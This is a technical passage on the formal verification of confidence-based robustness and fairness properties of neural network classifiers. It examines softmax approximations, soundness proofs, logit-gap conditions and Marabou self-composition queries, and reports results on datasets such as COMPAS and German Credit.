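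Even with five classes, the coarse bound can produce spurious counterexamples. In 2026 Athavale and colleagues compared the older method with their new tool, TwoSafe, on a network that classifies particles for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The network has 16 inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each and five classes. For a tolerance of 0.001 and κ = 0.9, the older method reported a counterexample to the asymmetric property after 1.30 seconds. TwoSafe proved the property in 0.70 seconds, so the counterexample was spurious. On ACAS Xu, which also has five outputs, the older method reported spurious counterexamples to the symmetric property at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 within about five seconds. TwoSafe proved the property at both thresholds, taking nearly two hours for each proof.

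At 0.99, the older method timed out on both networks after two hours, so its speed is a problem as well as its softmax error. A tighter approximation would remove spurious counterexamples but would not by itself make the solver fast enough for networks of this size.

The 2026 paper attributes the spurious counterexamples to the softmax approximation, and describes its error as growing linearly with the number of classes and reaching 0.40 for five. By the 2024 theorem, however, the error for five classes is at most 0.333 + 2δ, which is 0.343 with δ = 0.005 and would reach 0.40 only if δ were about 0.033. This bound also doesn't grow linearly. The third class adds 0.172, the fourth 0.096 and the fifth 0.065, and the bound has to level off because its first term can never exceed 1.

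## The case analysis in the soundness proof

The bound b limits how far f̂ can underestimate confidence. A proof that a "safe" verdict carries over to f must also show that f̂ and f assign the same classes, because the property compares the classes of two inputs. In 2024 Athavale and colleagues proved a theorem about classes and combined it with b in a soundness theorem. The soundness proof has two cases, one of which relies on an assumption about the perturbed input x′ that holds only for x. A mild condition on the approximated sigmoid closes this gap and removes the restriction that keeps the method from certifying networks with many classes.

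### The two theorems

The class-consistency theorem covers every input x and any number of classes n ≥ 2:

conf(f̂(x)) > 1/2 ⇒ class(f̂(x)) = class(f(x))

In words, if the replacement gives some class a score above 1/2, the original network assigns the input to the same class.

The soundness theorem starts from a property of f̂. Suppose that for all x and x′:

cond(x, x′, ε) and conf(f̂(x)) > κ − b ⇒ class(f̂(x)) = class(f̂(x′))

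Then for all x and x′:

cond(x, x′, ε) and conf(f(x)) > κ ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

The theorem ends with the clause "with conf(f̂(x)) > 1/2". Using the earlier value b = 0.182 for three classes, a user who wants a certificate for κ = 0.9 must prove the property of f̂ at 0.718.

The final clause stands outside "for all x and x′", so its scope is unclear. If it restricts x, the theorem certifies only inputs to which f̂ gives a confidence above 1/2. A user can avoid excluding any x with conf(f(x)) > κ by choosing κ ≥ 1/2 + b, since every such x then has conf(f̂(x)) > 1/2.

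### Why a score above 1/2 settles the class

If f̂ gives its top class i a score above 1/2, then f(x)ᵢ, the softmax score that f gives class i, is also above 1/2, because f̂ never overestimates a score. The scores of f are positive and sum to 1, so the other classes together have less than 1/2, and class i is the only top class of f. It is also the only top class of f̂, because f̂ gives each other class at most the score that f does, which is below 1/2.

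For the logits (2, 0.5, 0), f̂ gives class 1 a confidence of at least 0.681. Under f, the other two classes have a combined confidence of at most 0.319, so neither can be the top class.

The published proof uses the theorem about b to justify the step from f̂(x)ᵢ to f(x)ᵢ. That theorem limits how far f̂ can fall below f, but the step requires that f̂ never exceed f. The construction of f̂ guarantees this only if the sign of ln(n − 1) is corrected.

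### The two published cases

The soundness proof splits on the confidence that f̂ gives to x.

**Case 1: conf(f̂(x)) ≤ κ − b.** Let i be the class that f assigns to x. Then

conf(f(x)) = f(x)ᵢ ≤ f̂(x)ᵢ + b ≤ conf(f̂(x)) + b ≤ κ

The premise of f's property is false, so this pair cannot violate the property. For example, with κ = 0.9 and b = 0.182, an input with confidence 0.70 under f̂ has confidence at most 0.882 under f. The published proof also cites the assumption conf(f̂(x)) > 1/2 here, but the inequalities hold without it, even if f̂ and f assign x to different classes.

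**Case 2: conf(f̂(x)) > κ − b.** The proof applies class consistency to both inputs:

class(f̂(x)) = class(f(x)) and class(f̂(x′)) = class(f(x′))

If the property of f̂ makes the two classes on the left equal, the two on the right are equal too. This argument applies only to pairs that satisfy cond, since the property of f̂ does not restrict other pairs. The property of f exempts the same pairs, so the proof does not need to cover them.

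### The perturbed input

Case 2 uses class consistency at x′, but the theorem does not assume that the confidence at x′ is above 1/2. The asymmetric property covers x′ however low its confidence, and low confidence is common just across a class boundary. With three classes, for example, f̂ assigns a confidence of at most 1/3 to any input whose two largest logits are equal.

The published papers contain neither this objection nor the repair below. In the conference proceedings, Athavale and colleagues state the theorem with the same condition on x alone and refer to the extended version for the proof.

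Extending the final clause to x′ would make the proof valid but weaken the theorem. The theorem would then cover only pairs in which f̂ gives both inputs confidence above 1/2, so it could miss violations that only the asymmetric property rules out. For the symmetric property, the published argument already works if κ − b ≥ 1/2, because both inputs have conf(f) > κ and f̂ therefore gives both confidence above 1/2.

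Without a further assumption about σ̂, the class of x′ can change between f and f̂. Take the logits (0.01, 0, 0) and δ = 0.005. The original network chooses class 1. The replacement evaluates σ̂ at 0.01 − ln 2 for class 1 and at −0.01 − ln 2 for class 2:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sigmoid | 0.3356 | 0.3311 |
| Permitted error of σ̂ | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| Value of σ̂ | 0.3306 | 0.3361 |
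| Score in f̂, after subtracting δ | 0.3256 | 0.3311 |

Both errors are within the limit, yet f̂ ranks class 2 highest, tied with class 3. This can happen because the exact values differ by only 0.0044, and the two errors together can shift their difference by 0.01.

This can produce a false fairness certificate. An example is a network whose only input is a sensitive feature s, equal to 0 or 1, and whose logits are (0.01, 4s, −1). For s = 1, it predicts class 2 with a confidence of 0.975. For s = 0, it predicts class 1, so the network violates the fairness property at κ = 0.9. The lower third logit does not affect the scores of classes 1 and 2 in the table, so with the same σ̂, f̂ assigns class 2 to both inputs. Its confidence for s = 1 is at least 0.954, above the query's threshold of 0.718, so the verifier would examine this pair, find equal classes and return "safe".

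Such a reversal requires a very small top gap, so only inputs very close to a boundary are at risk. With three classes and δ = 0.005, the exact values for the two leading classes differ by more than 2δ once the gap exceeds about 0.0225. A proof still has to cover inputs this close to a boundary, and a sensitive feature can move an input there directly from a confident region.

### An increasing sigmoid preserves the class

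The error limit |σ̂(v) − σ(v)| ≤ δ does not require σ̂ to rise as v rises. Requiring this as well solves the problem.

Suppose that f assigns class i to an input and that no other logit ties with zᵢ. For each class, f̂ subtracts the largest other logit from the class's own. The difference is positive for class i and negative for any other class j, where it equals zⱼ − zᵢ. With c = −ln(n − 1), f̂ therefore evaluates σ̂ at a point above c for class i and below c for every other class. If σ̂ is increasing, class i gets the highest score, whatever the confidence.

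The argument only requires every value of σ̂ to the right of c to exceed every value to the left, which is weaker than requiring σ̂ to be increasing. σ̂ can therefore dip slightly elsewhere as long as this condition holds. A flat stretch around c would violate it, and f̂ could then give the two leading classes the same score when f does not. With δ = 0.005, the constant tail of σ̂ begins at −5.293, so c lies inside this tail when there are more than 200 classes.

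Fitting each straight segment separately could violate the condition. For negative v, the sigmoid curves upwards, so the best segment lies below it by the segment's maximum error at both ends. Suppose that a segment with an error of 0.001 ends at c, where one with an error of 0.002 begins. If the program selects segments by interval, the approximation drops by 0.001 at c, and f̂ can reverse the order of two classes whose logits are almost equal.

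The 2024 tool combines rising lines with minima, maxima and a sum instead of selecting its segments this way. These operations cannot turn rising functions into a falling one, so the gap is unlikely to affect the tool's published results. The 2026 comparison offers some further evidence. In it, the older method returned "safe" only for the two-class law-school network at κ = 0.6, with tolerances of 0.001 and 0.1. Athavale and colleagues confirmed all of these verdicts, for both the asymmetric and the symmetric property, with TwoSafe, which uses a different proof.

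Another repair is to leave the sigmoid out of the class comparison. Since f̂ has exactly the same logits as f, a verifier can determine both classes from the logits and use the approximated scores only for the confidence condition. TwoSafe's proof does this for x′. For the asymmetric property, it sets the threshold for x′ to 0.5, so the required logit gap is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The constraint then requires only that no logit exceed that of the class chosen for x′.

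The 2026 soundness lemma also makes the unsure case explicit. With three or more classes, a perturbed input x′ can have a confidence of 0.5 or less, and a condition requiring confidence above 0.5 would exclude it. Athavale and colleagues therefore replace 0.5 with 0 in the lemma's conclusion, so that it holds for an x′ of any confidence.

### The proof for one pair

The published proof puts "for all x and x′" inside each premise. Taken literally, the premise for f̂ is that all pairs of inputs are close and that f̂ is confident about all of them. Fixing one arbitrary pair at the start avoids this problem and makes the case split unnecessary.

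Assume that:

- the property of f̂ holds at the threshold κ − b;
- conf(f(x)) ≤ conf(f̂(x)) + b for every x;
- f̂ and f assign the same class to every input.

Now take any x and x′ with cond(x, x′, ε) and conf(f(x)) > κ.

1. By the error bound, conf(f̂(x)) ≥ conf(f(x)) − b > κ − b.
2. The pair satisfies cond, so the property of f̂ gives class(f̂(x)) = class(f̂(x′)).
3. Since f̂ and f always agree, class(f(x)) = class(f̂(x)) = class(f̂(x′)) = class(f(x′)).

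The pair was arbitrary, so the property holds for f.

This proof does not require f̂ to underestimate confidence. The published argument used that property only to prove class consistency. The proof for one pair therefore still works, with a smaller b, if the tool omits ln(n − 1). Step 1 uses the error bound only at inputs where f's confidence exceeds κ, so the smaller, κ-dependent shift from the previous section is also sound.

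### What the 1/2 condition costs

The previous section showed that the published condition requires κ ≥ 1/2 + b, which rules out ten classes. An exact sigmoid (δ = 0) would hardly lower this bound, which would still be 0.672 for three classes, 0.834 for five (both rounded up) and 1 for ten.

Even without the condition, the useful thresholds start at about 1/n + b. When the two largest logits tie, f̂ evaluates σ̂ at c for both classes. Since σ(c) = 1/n, the confidence of f̂ on a class boundary lies between 1/n − 2δ and 1/n. If κ − b is below this range, the premise holds on the boundary, and the property becomes plain global robustness, which fails for any network that changes class within a box of inputs. If κ − b ≥ 1/n, the premise does not hold on the boundary.

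The table gives these lower limits on κ for δ = 0.005.

| Classes n | 1/2 condition, subtracting b | 1/2 condition, κ-dependent shift | No 1/2 condition, subtracting b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.682 | 0.676 | 0.515 |
| 5 | 0.843 | 0.806 | 0.543 |
| 7 | 0.930 | 0.862 | 0.573 |
| 9 | 0.988 | 0.893 | 0.599 |
| 10 | none | 0.904 | 0.610 |
| 100 | none | 0.990 | 0.837 |

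For a ten-class image classifier, either change is enough to make the theorem apply. Making both lowers the limit to about 0.527, close to the minimum of 1/2 that the property requires. The solver may still fail to finish a query at this limit, and the network may not be robust there.

The condition also affects a published result. In 2024 Athavale and colleagues reported that their three-class COMPAS network was robust for confidence values above 0.5. If 0.5 was the threshold in the query about f̂, the soundness theorem certifies f only for confidence values from 0.682 up. If they shifted the threshold to certify f at 0.5, the query used about 0.32 or 0.33, which is roughly the confidence of f̂ on a class boundary. The published condition would then fail, and a "safe" verdict would be surprising for a network that uses more than one class. The first case seems more likely, but the paper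 does not say which threshold its plots show.

### Ties and exact thresholds

The definition of class(f(x)) selects the class with the largest score but doesn't specify a tie-breaking rule. This doesn't matter at x if κ ≥ 1/2, because a confidence above 1/2 rules out a tie, but a tie is still possible at x′. If the logits at x′ are (1, 1, 0) and x belongs to class 1, the pair violates the property only if the software breaks the tie in favour of class 2.

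A user can require f and f̂ to break ties by the same rule. This works if σ̂ satisfies the earlier condition around c, since f̂ then has the same tied classes as f. It is safer to count every tie at x′ as a violation. This choice also allows σ̂ to be flat around c, as long as σ̂ never falls. Every top class of f is then also a top class of f̂, so if f̂ has only one top class, f has the same one.

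For robustness over numerical inputs in a box, counting ties even makes the condition on σ̂ unnecessary, provided κ − b ≥ 1/2. Suppose f assigns x to class i with confidence above κ and assigns a nearby x′ to another class. Somewhere on the straight line between them, class i ties with another class for the largest logit. This point is at least as close to x as x′ is, so it also satisfies cond. f̂ gives both tied classes the same score because it evaluates σ̂ at c for both, so the verifier finds a violation for f̂. The argument fails for fairness because a sensitive feature such as gender can jump from one value to another without passing through a tie.

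The 2024 encoding does not count these ties because it reports a violation only if class i's score at x′ differs from the largest score there, and in a tie the two are equal. Marabou's linear constraints also allow ≤, ≥ and = but not strict inequalities. Checking whether some other class scores at least as high as class i avoids both problems.

TwoSafe uses non-strict constraints throughout. These admit tied inputs and inputs whose logit gap equals the limit, so the verifier may examine slightly more pairs than the property covers. This is sound, but it makes a threshold of exactly 0.5 useless, because the same boundary point could then serve as both x and x′, with a different class each time, and satisfy all the constraints.

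Equality in the confidence condition is simpler. If conf(f(x)) > κ, the error bound gives conf(f̂(x)) > κ − b, so relaxing this to conf(f̂(x)) ≥ κ − b only adds inputs. If κ − b is exactly 1/2, class consistency still holds at the added inputs when n ≥ 3. The top class has a true score of at least 1/2, and at least two other classes share the rest, so none of them can tie with it. With two classes, a tie is possible because both could have a score of exactly 1/2.

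### A checklist for such proofs

The table lists the cases that a soundness proof for the asymmetric property must cover. The last column describes the 2024 proof with the corrected sign.

| Case | What the proof must show | 2024 proof |
|---|---|---|
| The pair does not satisfy cond | The query for f̂ leaves out no pair that the property of f covers | Covered, since both use the same cond |
| conf(f(x)) ≤ κ | Nothing, since the premise is false | Covered |
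| conf(f(x)) > κ | The premise for f̂ is true | Covered by the error bound |
| The class of x | f̂ and f agree | Covered if κ − b ≥ 1/2 |
| x′ with conf(f̂(x′)) > 1/2 | f̂ and f agree | Covered by class consistency |
| x′ with conf(f̂(x′)) ≤ 1/2 | f̂ and f agree | Assumed without proof |
| x′ with tied largest logits | The tie counts as a violation, or f̂ and f break it in the same way | Not discussed |
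| Confidence exactly at a threshold | The query for f̂ includes every input that the property of f covers | Covered |
| Logit gaps beyond the fitted segments | The error limit and the order of the classes also hold in the constant tails | Error limit covered, order not discussed |

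## Confidence thresholds as conditions on logit gaps

A verifier can avoid both the error bound b and the class-consistency proof by keeping the network's logits unchanged and replacing only the confidence condition. Teuber and colleagues use the fact that an input can have confidence above κ only if its largest logit exceeds each of the others by a fixed amount, which depends on κ but not on the number of classes. The verifier then needs no approximated sigmoid and takes the classes directly from the original logits.

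### What high confidence requires

Suppose that class i has a softmax score above κ. Multiplying by the softmax denominator and moving all terms with exp(zᵢ) to the left gives

(1 − κ)·exp(zᵢ) > κ·(sum of exp(zⱼ) over all j ≠ i)

The sum on the right is at least as large as any one of its terms. Keeping a single rival j and taking logarithms gives

zᵢ − zⱼ > ln(κ/(1 − κ)) for every j ≠ i

Let γ = ln(κ/(1 − κ)). It is 0 for κ = 0.5, about 2.20 for κ = 0.9 and about 4.60 for κ = 0.99.

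The number of classes does not appear in the condition because the second step ignores all rivals but one. Additional rivals can only lower the confidence of class i, so the gap needed to reach the threshold is at least as large with more rivals as with one. Ignoring them therefore weakens the condition, which is safe because the condition is a premise.

No value larger than γ would work for every input. For example, with κ = 0.9 and the logits (2.2, 0, −10), the smaller gap is just above γ, and the confidence is 0.9002.

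For the top gap g, the condition g > γ is equivalent to σ(g) > κ, so this condition uses the upper of the two sigmoid bounds from the previous sections as the premise. The 2024 method of Athavale and colleagues uses the lower bound, σ(g − ln(n − 1)), and must reduce the threshold by b to compensate.

To prove soundness for the asymmetric property, suppose that a pair x, x′ violates it, with x in class i. Then zᵢ exceeds every other logit by more than γ at x, and some other logit is at least as large as zᵢ at x′. If the verifier shows that no pair allowed by cond meets these linear conditions, no violation exists. The argument holds for every κ above 1/2 and any number of classes, including the ten-class classifiers that the 2024 theorem could not certify.

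### What guarantees high confidence

Some requirements have a conclusion that demands high confidence, such as "the confidence must stay above 0.8". Logit gaps above γ do not prove this. If the nine other logits in a ten-class network are all 1.5 below the top one, every gap exceeds γ ≈ 1.39, but the confidence is only 0.33.

A sufficient condition is that every gap exceeds

γ + ln(n − 1) = ln((n − 1)κ/(1 − κ))

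Each rival's exponential is then less than exp(zᵢ)·(1 − κ)/((n − 1)κ). The sum of all n − 1 is less than exp(zᵢ)·(1 − κ)/κ, so the score of class i is greater than κ. If every gap equals γ + ln(n − 1), the score is exactly κ, so no smaller common limit on the gaps would guarantee a score above κ.

Afzal and colleagues state both conditions and the largest possible error. Let g be the logit of a class t minus the largest other logit.

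- Claim 1: If g < γ, the score of class t is below κ. Otherwise the score is at least κ/(κ + (n − 1)(1 − κ)).
- Claim 2: If g > γ + ln(n − 1), the score of class t is above κ. Otherwise the score is at most (n − 1)κ/((n − 1)κ + 1 − κ).

The first sentence of each claim states soundness, and the second states a bound on how far a spurious counterexample can be from a real one. The table shows which bound to use.

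| Condition on f | Replacement as a premise | Replacement as a conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Score above κ | g > γ | g > γ + ln(n − 1) |
| Score below κ | g < γ + ln(n − 1) | g < γ |

In the asymmetric property, "score above κ" is a premise, and the threshold on the logit gap is γ. In strong robustness, it is a conclusion, and the threshold is γ + ln(n − 1). Relaxed robustness allows the class to change if the confidence is below κ, so "score below κ" is a possible conclusion and the threshold is again γ.

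### The undecided band

For ten classes and κ = 0.8, the two limits are ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and ln 36 ≈ 3.58. A top gap below 1.39 rules out a confidence above 0.8, and a top gap above 3.58 guarantees it. Between these limits, whether the confidence exceeds 0.8 depends on the other logits.

The band is ln(n − 1) wide for every κ. With two classes its width is 0, so the gap condition is exact. The width is 0.69 for three classes, 2.20 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand.

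With these numbers, a verifier checking relaxed robustness searches for a nearby input that belongs to another class and has a top gap of at least 1.39. The true confidence of such an input can be as low as 0.8/(0.8 + 9 · 0.2) ≈ 0.31, although the user asked only about misclassifications with a confidence of at least 0.8. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, which Afzal and colleagues include in their experiments, it can be as low as 0.004. If running the original network shows that the violation is spurious, the query remains open because another input may be a real violation.

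Conversely, if the property requires the confidence to stay above 0.8, the verifier may reject an input whose true confidence is as high as 0.973.

The band has a more serious effect on smoothness, which limits how far the score of the original class may move in either direction. Suppose a ten-class network gives the original class of the image x* a score of 0.7 and the permitted change is 0.1, so the score must stay between 0.6 and 0.8. Claim 1 replaces "below 0.8" with g < 1.39, and Claim 2 replaces "above 0.6" with g > 2.60. No input satisfies both, so the verifier cannot prove smoothness even for a network whose scores never change.

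This happens whenever the interval of permitted scores is too narrow for the band. With ten classes and a permitted change of 0.1, the smallest limit in the smoothness experiments of Afzal and colleagues, it affects every image with an original score between 0.14 and 0.86. For scores of 0.9 or more, the upper limit is at least 1, so only the lower limit matters and a proof is possible.

### Comparison with the sigmoid-and-maximum method

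Every input that the gap condition admits also satisfies the premise of the 2024 method. To see this, take an input with a top gap g > γ, so that σ(g) > κ. The two sigmoid bounds differ by at most b − 2δ, and f̂ is at most 2δ below the lower one. Therefore

conf(f̂(x)) ≥ σ(g) − b > κ − b

The older method thus has to examine every input that the newer one examines, and usually more.

For five classes, κ = 0.9 and an exact sigmoid, the older method compares σ(g − ln 4) with 0.9 − 0.333 = 0.567. It has to check all inputs with a top gap above 1.65, while the newer method checks only those above 2.20. At a gap of 1.65 the confidence cannot exceed 0.84, so the older method also checks inputs that the property does not cover. The next table gives the same comparison for other thresholds.

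| κ | Older method checks top gaps above | Newer method checks top gaps above | Highest possible confidence at the older limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.698 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.39 | 0.778 |
| 0.9 | 1.65 | 2.20 | 0.840 |
| 0.99 | 2.03 | 4.60 | 0.884 |
| 0.999 | 2.07 | 6.91 | 0.888 |

The older limit never rises above ln 8 ≈ 2.08, while the newer limit grows without bound as κ approaches 1. Teuber and colleagues reached a threshold of κ = 1 − 10⁻⁷ in experiments on whether a pruned network still makes the same decisions, and at that threshold the newer limit is about 16.1.

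Teuber and colleagues compare the methods by their largest errors, where the error is the distance from κ down to the lowest confidence that a method still admits. For the gap condition, this error is

κ − κ/(κ + (n − 1)(1 − κ))

They prove that its maximum over κ ≥ 1/2 is (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², the first term of b. With three or more classes, the two methods are equally precise only if the sigmoid is exact and κ is the threshold that gives this maximum (κ = 0.667 for five classes and 0.75 for ten).

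Most of the improvement comes from choosing the threshold well. If the older method used the smaller shift that depends on κ instead of b, and the sigmoid were exact, it would examine the same inputs as the gap condition. The gap condition would still be simpler, because it needs n − 1 linear inequalities for each class instead of a sigmoid with 35 segments.

In an appendix, Afzal and colleagues compare their approximation with the 2024 bounds in a different way. They treat κ as a lower bound on the score and call this bound tighter wherever κ > σ(g). The argument fails because the true score at those inputs is at most σ(g), so κ is above the score.

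The limits for κ = 0.9 plausibly explain the older method's spurious counterexample on the five-class particle network. TwoSafe, the 2026 tool by Athavale and colleagues, uses the gap condition, so only the older method treats an input with a top gap between 1.65 and 2.20 as confident.

This explanation is less convincing for the spurious counterexamples on ACAS Xu. The two methods have similar limits there, 0.37 and 0.41 at κ = 0.6, and 0.84 and 0.85 at κ = 0.7. An approximated sigmoid with δ = 0.005 can lower the older method's limits only to about 0.32 and 0.80. A counterexample could fall in such a narrow range, but it may also be that the older tool doesn't follow the published formula exactly.

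### Where precision is still lost

The error of the gap condition depends on the number of classes, even though γ does not. The condition applies to each rival separately, so an input can satisfy it even when many rivals, each weak enough alone, together make up a large share of the total score.

For ten classes, the lowest admitted confidence is 0.5 at κ = 0.9 and 0.917 at κ = 0.99. For a hundred classes, it is only 0.5 even at κ = 0.99. In general, the lowest admitted confidence for n classes is 0.5 when κ = 1 − 1/n, so a thousand-class network needs κ = 0.999 to reach 0.5.

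A complete verifier for ReLU networks can settle a query with gap conditions exactly, because the conditions are linear. Its counterexamples are real for the gap conditions but may be spurious for the confidence threshold. Splitting the input box or the neurons further does not remove these spurious counterexamples, because the error comes from replacing the threshold with gap conditions, not from the analysis of the network.

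### Tangent conditions

More linear conditions can remove part of this error. In terms of the gaps gⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ, the score of class i is at least κ exactly when

ln(sum of exp(−gⱼ) over all j ≠ i) ≤ −γ

The left side is a log-sum-exp, which is convex, so the logits that satisfy the inequality form a convex set. A solver that accepts convex constraints, like the one Wei and colleagues used for their softmax bounds, could therefore use the inequality directly, without any error from softmax.

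Solvers that accept only linear constraints can use tangents instead. The conditions below are a derivation from convexity, not theorems taken from the papers discussed above. A tangent to a convex function never rises above the function, so replacing the left side by a tangent can only enlarge the set of admitted logits. At any point where all gaps are equal, the tangent is ln(n − 1) minus the average gap. High confidence therefore requires

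average gap ≥ γ + ln(n − 1)

With ten classes, a confidence of at least κ = 0.8 requires an average gap of at least 3.58. The earlier input with nine gaps of 1.5 passes the original gap condition but fails this one. By the sufficient condition, a smallest gap of 3.58 guarantees a confidence of at least 0.8.

Adding only a condition on the average gap improves the worst-case confidence very little, because one very weak rival class can raise the average. If eight gaps are 1.39 and the ninth is 22, the average is 3.68, but the confidence is only about 0.33. Without the new condition, the minimum confidence was 0.31.

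The same derivation works for any group of k rivals, since the group's exponentials sum to no more than those of all rivals. The average gap within the group must be at least γ + ln k. When k = 1, this is the original condition. In the example with the very weak rival, the eight strong rivals have an average gap of 1.39, below the required 1.39 + ln 8 ≈ 3.47, so this condition excludes the input.

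For five classes there are 15 such groups. With κ = 0.9, using all of them raises the lowest admitted confidence from 0.692 to 0.857. For ten classes and κ = 0.8, it rises from 0.31 to 0.69, but this requires 511 conditions per class.

A verifier can avoid this number by adding conditions only when it needs them. Suppose that the solver returns an input whose true confidence is below κ. Let wⱼ be rival j's share of the sum of the rivals' exponentials at that input. The tangent at this point gives the condition

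sum of wⱼ·gⱼ ≥ γ + sum of wⱼ·ln(1/wⱼ)

with the shares wⱼ held fixed. The tangent equals the log-sum-exp at the point where it touches, so the returned input fails the new condition. No input with a confidence of at least κ fails it. The verifier can add the condition and run the solver again, and it can stop after any number of rounds without losing soundness.

Tangents help only when the verifier searches for high-confidence violations, as it does for the asymmetric and symmetric properties and for relaxed robustness. For strong robustness, a low-confidence input can be a violation. Such inputs lie outside the convex set, so a tangent condition could exclude real violations.

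The sufficient condition allows each rival the same share of the remaining score 1 − κ, but any positive shares qⱼ that add up to 1 also work, with the condition gⱼ > γ + ln(1/qⱼ) for every rival j. With ten classes and κ = 0.8, giving 92% to one rival and 1% to each of the other eight lowers the required gap for the first from 3.58 to 1.47 and raises it for the others to 5.99. This suits inputs with one serious rival. A verifier can try several choices of shares and accept an input if the condition holds for at least one.

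## Turning the property into a query for an existing verifier

Most verifiers search for one input that violates a condition on the output of one network. A two-safety property concerns two runs of the network, so a user has to combine both runs into a single run of a larger network.

### Two copies of one network

Athavale and colleagues (2024) use self-composition, a technique from program verification. They duplicate every variable and constraint of f̂. Both copies have the same weights, but the first receives x and the second receives x′. For robustness, linear constraints keep each difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ between −εᵢ and εᵢ.

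The solver looks for values that satisfy a set of constraints, so the query is the negation of the property:

cond(x, x′, ε) and conf(f̂(x)) > t and class(f̂(x)) ≠ class(f̂(x′))

Here t is the threshold for f̂, which is κ − b in the soundness theorem. An "unsat" answer from the verifier proves that f̂ satisfies the property at threshold t.

The solver treats every input as a real number, so categorical features need some care. Athavale and colleagues give each value of such a feature its own input, which is 1 if the value applies and 0 otherwise. If the query does not restrict these inputs to 0 and 1, the solver also searches through impossible applicants. Verification is still sound, but the solver can return meaningless counterexamples.

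Self-composition doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the number of possible on/off patterns. A network with 15 ReLUs has 32,768 possible patterns, and its self-composition has about a billion. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) reports that the verifiers of 2017 could not handle global robustness, but that later work showed verifying global properties is feasible. The paper suggests that trained networks may use only a small part of their possible patterns.

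### Comparing classes with maxima

Marabou has no operation that returns the class with the largest score, and it has no "not equal" constraint. Athavale and colleagues therefore run a separate query for each class i. With s for the scores of the first copy and s′ for those of the second, the query contains:

- m = max(s₁, …, sₙ) and m > t, so the first copy is confident.
- m − sᵢ = 0, so class i wins in the first copy.
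- m′ = max(s′₁, …, s′ₙ) and m′ − s′ᵢ ≠ 0, so class i does not win in the second copy.

For example, let the scores be (0.10, 0.80, 0.05) in the first copy and (0.50, 0.40, 0.05) in the second. In the query for class 2, m − s₂ is 0 and m′ − s′₂ is 0.10, so the pair is a violation if t is below 0.80. The property holds only if the verifier returns "unsat" for the queries for all n classes.

To express "not equal", the 2024 paper checks m′ − s′ᵢ < 0 and m′ − s′ᵢ > 0 separately. The first case is impossible, because a maximum is never smaller than one of its entries. The second needs a strict inequality, which Marabou lacks, and relaxing it to m′ − s′ᵢ ≥ 0 would make it true for every pair. The constraint recommended earlier, which counts ties as violations, avoids this problem:

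max(s′ⱼ over all j ≠ i) ≥ s′ᵢ

Marabou can decide such constraints exactly by splitting them into cases. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule for y = max(x₁, x₂). The solver first requires y − x₁ ≥ 0 and y − x₂ ≥ 0. It then considers the case y − x₁ ≤ 0, where x₁ is the maximum, and the case y − x₂ ≤ 0, where x₂ is. To choose what to split next, it adds up how far the current values violate the remaining constraints and picks the constraint with the greatest effect on this total.

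### Building the sigmoid from minima and maxima

The scores depend on the approximated sigmoid σ̂, which has 35 straight segments. Marabou has no "if v lies in this interval, use this line" constraint, so Athavale and colleagues select the right line with minima and maxima. A minimum needs no new constraint type, since min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b).

Left of 0, the sigmoid curves upwards, so the correct segment is the highest of the lines. Right of 0, it curves downwards, so the correct segment is the lowest. With two lines on each side, the construction is:

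S₁ = min(max(0, q₁, q₂), 0.5)

S₂ = max(min(1, q₃, q₄), 0.5)

σ̂ = S₁ + S₂ − 0.5

For example, let q₁ = 0.25 + 0.07v, q₂ = q₃ = 0.5 + 0.2v and q₄ = 0.75 + 0.07v. At v = −1, S₁ is 0.3 and S₂ is 0.5, so σ̂ = 0.3, compared with a true value of 0.269. At v = 2, S₁ is 0.5 and S₂ is 0.89, so σ̂ = 0.89, compared with a true value of 0.881.

The paper prints the second formula with 0.5 and 1 swapped, as max(min(0.5, q₃, q₄), 1). This is almost certainly a misprint, because the expression always equals 1 and would give every positive v the score 1.

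A three-class network needs six of these sigmoids, one for each class in each copy. Wu and colleagues describe a newer Marabou mode that accepts the sigmoid itself. The mode starts with a linear approximation and refines it whenever a counterexample turns out to be spurious. Using this mode would remove the error δ, but Marabou's completeness guarantee covers only piecewise linear constraints.

### The 2024 experiments

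Athavale and colleagues trained fully connected networks with up to 50 neurons on four public datasets. German Credit labels 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. The task in Adult is to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Law School covers about 27,000 students, and the task is to predict who passes the bar exam. COMPAS concerns reoffending. The networks' accuracies were 0.71 on German Credit, 0.77 on Adult, 0.94 on Law School and 0.74 on COMPAS. Larger networks were no more accurate.

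Some of these accuracies are barely higher than a network would get by always giving the more common answer. In German Credit, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, and in Adult, about three quarters of the people earn $50,000 or less. A network that almost always gives the same answer is easy to certify as robust.

The robustness queries used tolerances from 0.001 to 1 and thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. The German Credit network passed only at thresholds above 0.75, while the other three networks passed above 0.5. Their proofs took at most 50 seconds.

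The fairness queries gave more varied results:

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | proved | 10.2 s |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | proved | 11.5 s |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | counterexample | 7.4 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | counterexample | 18.3 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample | 25.8 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | proved | 171 min 15 s |

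For gender in COMPAS, Athavale and colleagues report counterexamples at all confidence values.

They do not state how much the other features could differ in these queries. The German Credit results suggest a tolerance close to 0. Suppose two nearby applicants of the same gender receive different classes, and we change the first applicant's gender. If the first applicant's class stays the same, the changed applicant and the second applicant form a fairness violation. If it changes, the original and changed versions of the first applicant form one. Apart from near-ties, every pair that breaks robustness would therefore imply a fairness violation at 0.5, provided the fairness query allowed the same differences in the other features.

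### The COMPAS certificate

For ethnicity, the proof at 0.999 took almost 400 times as long as finding the counterexample at 0.99. Athavale and colleagues certified the network as fair above 0.999 and found it unfair below 0.969, the true confidence of a counterexample. They left the range in between undecided. The table's counterexample at 0.99 lies in this range, so it shows that f̂ is unfair at 0.99 but does not show that f is.

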